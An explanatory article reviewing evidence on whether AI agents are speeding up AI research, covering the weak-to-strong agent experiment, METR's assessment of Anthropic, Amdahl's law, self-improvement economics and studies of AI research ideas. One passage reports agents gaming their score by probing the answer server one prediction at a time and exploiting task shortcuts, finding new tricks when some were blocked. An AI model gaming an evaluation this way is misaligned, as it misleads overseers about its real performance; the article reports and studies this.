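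Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the choice of moments helped the models, since the researcher had gone wrong in every one. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview's suggestions won 64% of the time when the researcher took a detour and 20% of the time otherwise, they would win more than half of all comparisons only if over two-thirds of the researchers' steps were detours. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, but there were so few that chance could account for part of the improvement.

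Favaro and Clark add two arguments that don't depend on these numbers. They point out that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, fix what breaks and try again, and Claude already does this work well. They also suggest that taste may resemble skills that models once lacked but later acquired, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

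The comparison with jokes has a weakness. People can tell immediately whether someone has explained a joke correctly, so developers can easily collect examples and feedback for training. But the value of a research direction may take months to show, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced.

Favaro and Clark themselves call it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs can produce good research judgement. In one of their three scenarios, more computing power and data don't produce that judgement, and progress stalls until someone finds a new design. They consider this unlikely because every capability they can measure has improved along the same curve so far. But judgement about which problems matter is among the hardest capabilities to measure, so that record is least useful for predicting it.

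### Nine agents and one open problem

Favaro and Clark's main example of Claude designing its own experiments is an April 2026 project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If future models become more capable than their human supervisors, people will have to train them with imperfect guidance. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one.

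The weak "teacher" was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the strong "student" was a Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher labelled the training examples and made mistakes, and a researcher had to find a way of training the student that overcame those mistakes. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

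$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Here $w$ is the teacher's performance, $s$ is the student's performance after training with the teacher's help, and $c$ is the student's performance after training on correct labels. For example, accuracies of $w = 60\%$, $s = 70\%$ and $c = 80\%$ would give a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The team then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated environment. The agents had the code for the earlier methods, a forum for posting findings, and a shared store of programs. They could send predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

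Nobody told the agents what steps to follow. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence from idea to plan to full training had made the results worse, because it led agents to start compute-heavy runs before testing the assumption behind an idea. Without the sequence, they tended to run a quick, small experiment first. The agent in the persona project did almost the opposite, settling on a direction after some basic results.

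Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another checked whether the teacher's label for each example fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples, trained only on the half that fitted best, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues called this method "alien" and reported that agents succeeded in several directions the team had expected to fail.

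The comparison with the two researchers is less impressive than it looks from the scores. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents also started from the score the researchers had reached, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic's summary of the study. They could check their scores as often as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test. The experiment shows that agents can make large gains on a problem that isn't easy, but not how a team of people would have done with 800 hours and the same freedom.

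### What people had fixed in advance

People chose the problem, the two models, the data and the scoring metric. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction. When the team ran nine agents without assigned directions, they improved more slowly and ended with a lower score because they converged on a few familiar approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

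Wen and colleagues measured this crowding by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and calculating the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents in nine different families give about 3.2 bits, and nine agents in the same family give zero. Without assigned directions, the entropy fell quickly.

The short list of vague directions was a small contribution for people to make, but the agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated beforehand. The pool leaned heavily towards a few directions, including self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Clark raised the same point in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), writing that the real question was when machines could propose their own research directions effectively, since this was "the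 only meaningful role a human played" in the project.

People also had to keep the agents from gaming the score. The agents took the test examples they were least sure of, changed one prediction at a time, and learned the correct answer from whether the score went up when they resubmitted. On a second task, judging solutions to math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

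The results transferred unevenly. The agents' best method also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks, but a second method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking the larger model for its preferences was too crude. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

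The sceptics' main objection applies to this experiment, because the agents succeeded on a task with a score. Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8, which failed both shadow evaluations. The successful agents had a budget about twelve times what the persona agent spent, but they also knew after every attempt whether they had made progress, so they could rely on hill climbing instead of judgement.

Wen and colleagues use this to support their view. They write that if taste only means picking the directions that end up working, it is debatable whether research needs taste "or just diversity". A company that can afford a thousand cheap attempts can keep the best one, so it doesn't have to choose as well as a person with time for only one project. This works as long as the score correctly identifies the best attempt. Wen and colleagues accept that condition, and expect the main human work in alignment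 research to become designing tests that agents can't game.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Three months after the essay, Anthropic published a measure of AI's role across all its research and development, including work without a score. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee agents. It estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

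Claude "leads" work when it does more than collaborate with a person, although people still supervise it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes leading as making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. Such decisions can range from picking the next setting to test to deciding whether the company should pursue a line of research at all. In June, Favaro and Clark still assigned that last decision to people. The 26% is therefore probably mostly work in which a person set the goal and Claude decided how to reach it.

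Anthropic's own models rated the work. A model may give another model too much credit, but a constant bias wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% within six months. A change in the mix of work could explain more of the rise. Favaro and Clark describe how Claude made over 800 fixes in April to reduce one type of error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so the work probably would never have been done without Claude. If people led 100 projects and then gave Claude 35 more that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude would lead 26% of the projects while people still led 100. How far this applies to Anthropic's figure depends on how the company weights large and small tasks.

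Even so, such a fast rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents only carry out instructions. Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, which would help show how much of the increase comes from harder work and how much from additional work.

### Why Patel changed his mind

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has described this target cautiously, as an "internal belief" about what it "may have" by then, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, an investor newsletter article. A target reflects a company's plans more than what is possible, and in November OpenAI still described its coding agents' performance in AI research as uneven. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a similar timeline from Clark, who sees a 60% or higher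 chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

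Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's results in mathematics. Two years earlier, he had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models didn't use their vast knowledge to connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. By November 2026 they were doing so, and had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the models solved the prize problem without this ability.

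Patel thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. AI companies want a method that makes training cheaper or a model smarter, whether or not anyone can explain it. His example is the Transformer, published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to pass information across long texts. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the whole design two years sooner. On this account, someone persistent enough could make a great deal of progress by combining ideas that already exist.

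Cindy Wu, a critic on X, answered that someone has to define a metric before it can be improved. In her view, most of the work of building advanced AI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't game. The agents that extracted answers from Wen and colleagues' server illustrate her point.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to help with tasks beyond those they were developed for. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with school mathematics and simple coding and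 later became useful in many other fields.

That history is the best evidence that skill gained on scored tasks can carry over to unscored ones, but the transfer has been partial. Patel himself notes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do the job of his video editor. His measures also differ in how quickly an agent can get a result from them. An agent can quickly check predictions on unseen text, but to test whether a new learning method produces a model that masters new games, it must first train a model with that method. It therefore gets far fewer attempts at the second problem and has to choose them better.

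### Erdil's later date

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Patel hosted him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The forecasts in this debate concern different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
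| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| OpenAI | It has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark | A model fully trains its successor | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil expects that in 2027 models will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He doesn't argue that models lack creativity, and he disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about what happens once AI does AI research. Kokotajlo expects a feedback loop in which better models find more efficient ways to use the same chips and data, and so produce still better models. To compress ten years of progress into a few months, the loop would have to keep producing large improvements for many rounds. Erdil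 thinks the evidence for that is thin and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

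## The view that AI research speeds up even if the limits remain

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about what happens once AI does all of AI research. A speed-up could begin well before that, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Researchers at AI companies spend much of their time writing code, watching training runs and hunting for bugs. If agents take over this work, the same people can test more of their own ideas each month. Agents that only do well-specified work could then speed up AI research a great deal despite their lack of creativity.

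This view requires less of agents than Patel's does. Patel expects agents' persistence to make up for their missing judgement, whereas on this view people continue to supply the judgement. The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the work agents can take over and how far progress depends on the work left to people.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why adding processors to a computer often helps less than people expect. Part of a program has to run one step after another, and extra processors do nothing for that part. The same reasoning applies to any job that someone can only partly speed up. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the remaining $1-p$ takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

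$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

A ten-week research project might have six weeks of coding and experiments and four weeks of reading, thinking and discussion. An agent 100 times faster than a person would cut the six weeks to about two and a half working hours. The project would still take just over four weeks, so with $p = 0.6$ and $s = 100$ it would be about 2.5 times faster. If coding and experiments had filled nine of the ten weeks, $p$ would be 0.9 and the project would be about 9.2 times faster.

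Once agents are fast, making them even faster adds little. With $p = 0.6$, an agent ten times faster than a person gives a gain of 2.17, one a hundred times faster gives 2.46, and no agent can give more than 2.5. That maximum rises only if agents take over more kinds of work.

The slow part includes everything people still have to do, such as checking the agent's work, and any time spent waiting. If every week of coding that a researcher hands over requires half a day of checking, then $s$ can't exceed ten, however fast the agent runs. The honesty of agents' reports therefore matters for speed as well as for safety. Similarly, if a training run needs three days on the available chips, an agent that writes the code in a minute doesn't shorten the run.

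### When people change how they work

Amdahl's law treats the amounts of coding and thinking that a project needs as fixed. But researchers change the balance when one of them becomes much faster. A researcher choosing between five training methods might once have spent a week working out which was the most promising. If agents can build and test all five overnight, that week of thought may be unnecessary, even though the agents' judgement hasn't improved.

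Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are more like butter and margarine. If people divide their time in the way that gets the most research done, the overall gain is

$$S = \left[p\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-p)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

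where $p$ is now the share of their time that the work took before agents. Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives Amdahl's law. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the gain approaches $s^p$, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. The table gives the results for an agent that is 100 times faster than a person.

| How the two kinds of work combine | Gain with $p = 0.6$ | Gain with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe, $\sigma = 0$ (Amdahl's law) | 2.5 | 9.2 |
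| Hard to replace, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 4.7 | 27.7 |
| Cobb–Douglas, $\sigma = 1$ | 15.8 | 63.1 |
| Easy to replace, $\sigma = 2$ | 60.4 | 90.1 |

The estimated speed-up thus depends far more on the assumption about how well trials can substitute for judgement than on the speed of the agents. The largest gains are unrealistic, since a company that ran sixty times as many experiments would also need the chips for them. Still, to show that agents' lack of judgement caps the speed-up, a sceptic also has to argue that fast, cheap trials are a poor replacement for it.

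### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much finished code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was producing. His measure, researcher uplift, is how much faster people would have to work at everything they do to achieve the same without AI.

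He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the Cobb–Douglas case, eight times as much code then gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times as much research.

This result barely depends on $\sigma$, because Kwa started from the amount of code people produced and worked back to how much faster they must have been coding. If code is a poor replacement for other work, people who can code faster move their time elsewhere, so it would take a very large speed-up to produce eight times the code. With $\sigma = 0.5$, coding would have to be 23 times faster and would take up 17% of people's time, for an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good replacement, people spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. With $\sigma = 3$, coding would be about four times faster and take up 95% of their time, for an uplift of 3.07.

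At $\sigma = 0$, an eightfold increase is impossible. Researchers freed from all coding could do at most twice as much of everything else, and would only have a use for twice as much code. So if the extra code is useful, research at Anthropic doesn't follow the strict form of Amdahl's law.

Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than the code an important experiment depends on. This lowered his estimate of the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. He settled on about 2.5 and thought the true figure was probably above 2.

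The calculation's weakest point is its assumption that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2023. Models may write more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided for each task whether software developers could use AI. The ten developers who did both kinds of task wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use it. If Kwa divides Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code by 1.83, the trial's central estimate, it drops to 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

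People also use agents to write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Some people may enjoy coding more with AI. People are also poor judges of whether AI speeds up their work. For example, the developers in the 2025 trial thought it had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

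Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One accepted that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, and Kwa's square-root rule then gives an uplift of about 1.6. The colleague also questioned whose work the average covers, since Anthropic's merged code includes code for products that earn money without advancing research.

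Kwa's reply about code length is fairly strong. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so a change from human to AI style can't account for much of the increase. Kwa also left AI's help with reading, planning and analysis out of his estimate. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. It is harder for outsiders to judge how useful the extra code is, because only Anthropic can see what it does.

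More output per researcher raises the pace of research by a smaller factor. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress and that the gains were mainly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa thinks this is compatible with his estimate because research also needs computing power. He cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is researchers' speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

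### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

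METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view. The main measurement behind this conclusion uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

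| Analysis | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making almost two years of progress in one year. METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers, and offers two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

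The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), a reader on the forum LessWrong, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. A one-off jump could come from a larger family of models, while a lasting speed-up in research should produce a steeper slope. Even dprkay's version has a steeper slope, so the disagreement is mostly about how much steeper it is.

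METR is less certain about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR offered no decisive evidence on the cause.

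METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

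Anthropic's own figures were similar. Its public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said the true figure might be higher. This agreement adds only a little confidence, since both organisations used Anthropic's data.

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that research can speed up while agents still lack judgement. Anthropic's progress accelerated in the same months that agents failed the shadow evaluations and people still led most of the company's research. But the benchmarks are mostly tasks with clear answers, so they show that Anthropic got better at building models that do such tasks. Lorica rightly says it is unclear how far this carries over to more complex work.

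### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

The feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects, in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next, requires the pace of research to keep rising. A company that doubled its pace and then held it there for years would not meet this condition. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the pace would keep rising. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in the number of researchers or chips.

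Better models may not be enough for this, because the easiest improvements may already be gone. The economists describe the strength of each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Let $\dot A$ be the rate at which efficiency improves, and $C$ the capability of the models. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

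$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product is the effect through AI, in which better algorithms raise capability, which speeds up discovery. If the total is above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%, so growth gets faster. If it is below 1, each round adds less than the last and the acceleration fades.

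If agents lack the creativity to choose good research questions, the need for people to choose them can increasingly limit progress, so improving the agents speeds up discovery less and less. A shortage of computing power could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An earlier attempt to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for computing power in experiments was inconclusive.

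Using rough values for the other links, the economists calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual increase at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point if the gain is spread evenly. The economists think the engineers' figure is too high.

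The assumption of an even spread is doubtful, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

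The November assessment convinced some forecasters that the feedback loop is already strong. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Both forecasts assume that the gains keep compounding, which requires more than a doubled pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thorough it was or what METR found.

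### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so it replaces $C$ in the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, which is otherwise unchanged.

AI research could therefore accelerate while models improve slowly at most other work. This might happen if larger models overtake people at optimising algorithms but lack the data to learn other skills. The acceleration stays narrow if the share of algorithmic gains that carries over to broad capability shrinks quickly enough.

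Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with faster progress in areas where a program can check the result, such as software, games and mathematics, and slower progress in messier fields. They admit that dividing fields this cleanly is a strong simplification. Even a narrow acceleration could have large effects, because software and mathematics are already a large part of the economy's technical work.

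Narrowness can also halt the loop inside AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that agents can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would fall by no more than half. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of working hours. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress is fast until the process that agents can't improve accounts for most of the compute.

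Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Anthropic's test of speeding up training code measures this general kind of work. The economists expect agents to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. An architecture that does well in a small test may fail in a large one, so checking it can require an expensive training run.

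Missing creativity could matter most here, because if agents exhaust the cheap improvements, further progress would again depend on people who can choose which expensive idea to try. But an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might instead find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with many other tasks. Patel's example of the Transformer, which researchers built for translation, shows that such spillovers are possible, though nobody can say how often to expect them.

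### Organisations and the pace of change

Kapoor and Narayanan, who conceived the shadow evaluations, doubt that progress on scored tasks will turn into broad self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks and would miss this gap. All three still expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

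METR's figures don't contradict them, since METR measured performance on scored tasks, where they already expected fast progress. The shadow evaluations can't show whether the gap between scored tasks and open-ended work is growing, because they tested models from only one period. On the scientific problems of *Into the Unknown*, Opus 5.5 met more of the research criteria than Opus 4.8 did, so performance on open-ended work is improving too. To show a widening gap, the team would have to find that this performance improves more slowly than performance on scored tasks, which its planned repeats with newer models and scaffolds might reveal.

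Kapoor and colleagues' second argument is that, outside the AI companies, human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will, although they call AI transformative. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, even instant discovery would only shorten the process from twelve years to eight. They want researchers to ask next how to speed up trials, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

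This applies less directly to AI research. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers without recruiting patients or waiting for a regulator. Research inside the companies could therefore double in speed while hospitals, courts and schools change slowly. In that case, METR and Kapoor et al. would both be right.

The two speeds aren't fully independent, however, because AI companies need the outside world to pay for their chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a second loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more computing power. Slow adoption or public resistance would weaken that loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress continues to depend on ever more computing power, even small delays in putting models to use could slow the research that produces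 the next ones.

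## Whether agents' ideas are original

How much AI research people will still have to do depends partly on whether agents can come up with original ideas. The first careful test, in 2024, favoured the agent. Later studies of the same kind were less favourable, but in 2026 models began to solve famous problems in mathematics.

### Ideas judged on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each had ten days to write one proposal on a topic such as bias, coding or factual accuracy. All the proposals concerned prompting, or improving a model's answers by changing its instructions, because such ideas take few resources to test. Each writer earned $300, plus another $1,000 if their idea was among the five rated best.

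The competing agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Si and colleagues matched the topics of the human and AI proposals and had a model rewrite them all in the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than guessing at telling the human and AI proposals apart.

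79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 versus 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 versus 4.68), but neither of these differences was significant.

The writers probably didn't submit their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed often. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half ranked near the top or bottom. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For papers submitted to ICLR, where reviewers can see results, agreement was 72%.

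The novelty scores also don't measure how often the agent repeated itself. Only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct. A reviewer who reads a handful of proposals can't notice this, so each one may seem new even if the agent keeps repeating the same few ideas.

### The same ideas after the experiments

A proposal that sounds original can still fail when someone carries it out. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. The researchers chose their preferred topics but were each given an idea at random. They could change details such as the dataset, but had to keep the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

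| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. When each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. However, reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the comparison by project is safer.

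The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment can't change whether someone had the idea before. The first reviewers may have been influenced by how the proposals were written, or the second group, who read full papers, may have seen more clearly how much the methods resembled earlier work. Careless execution is a less likely cause. The researchers who worked on AI ideas spent fewer hours (94 versus 113), but reviewers rated their code equally good and their projects almost equally faithful to the original proposals.

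After execution, the AI ideas were about as novel as a set of fairly ordinary human ideas. This is weaker than the 2024 result had suggested, but still respectable for a model from that year.

### Ideas that already existed

Reviewers can mistake an old idea for a new one if they don't know the earlier paper. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) therefore asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research had copied something and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of them with Si and colleagues' program, and the other 14 were showcase examples from that team and from The AI Scientist.

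The experts gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the earlier papers, who confirmed the overlap in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The share rises to 36% if cases where those researchers couldn't be reached are included.

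One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty that the 2024 study had showcased. Every part of its method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper. Its "resonance graph", for example, was the earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the 2024 study hadn't noticed the overlap.

Software didn't help much to detect copied ideas. The idea-writing program checked its proposals against published papers but discarded only about 1% of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also made 480 proposals that deliberately paraphrased existing papers. Two models recognised about 89% of these when they were shown the source. When the models had to search for the source first, one caught 51% and the other 69%. Turnitin, a commercial service, caught none of the 36 that Gupta and Pruthi submitted to it.

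The instruction to presume copying may have made the experts too suspicious, and researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered four of the scores by two points or more. Those researchers may also have been biased, since they were judging whether someone had borrowed from them. The study's main gap is that the experts saw no proposals by people. Human researchers also reinvent methods they have never read about, so nobody knows how 24% compares with the human rate.

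### How far ideas move from the starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested on a much larger scale whether agents stay close to existing work in ways less extreme than copying. They grouped papers from three leading AI conferences by their shared references and kept 19 research areas. They then drew five related papers at a time (the "seed literature") from a single area, gave an agent the titles and abstracts, and asked it to propose a new idea.

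Researchers tested four frameworks with six open-weight models and obtained 37,802 usable ideas. The frameworks ranged from a single request to a conversation between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student". All four called for novelty, and one required ideas "unlike anything seen before".

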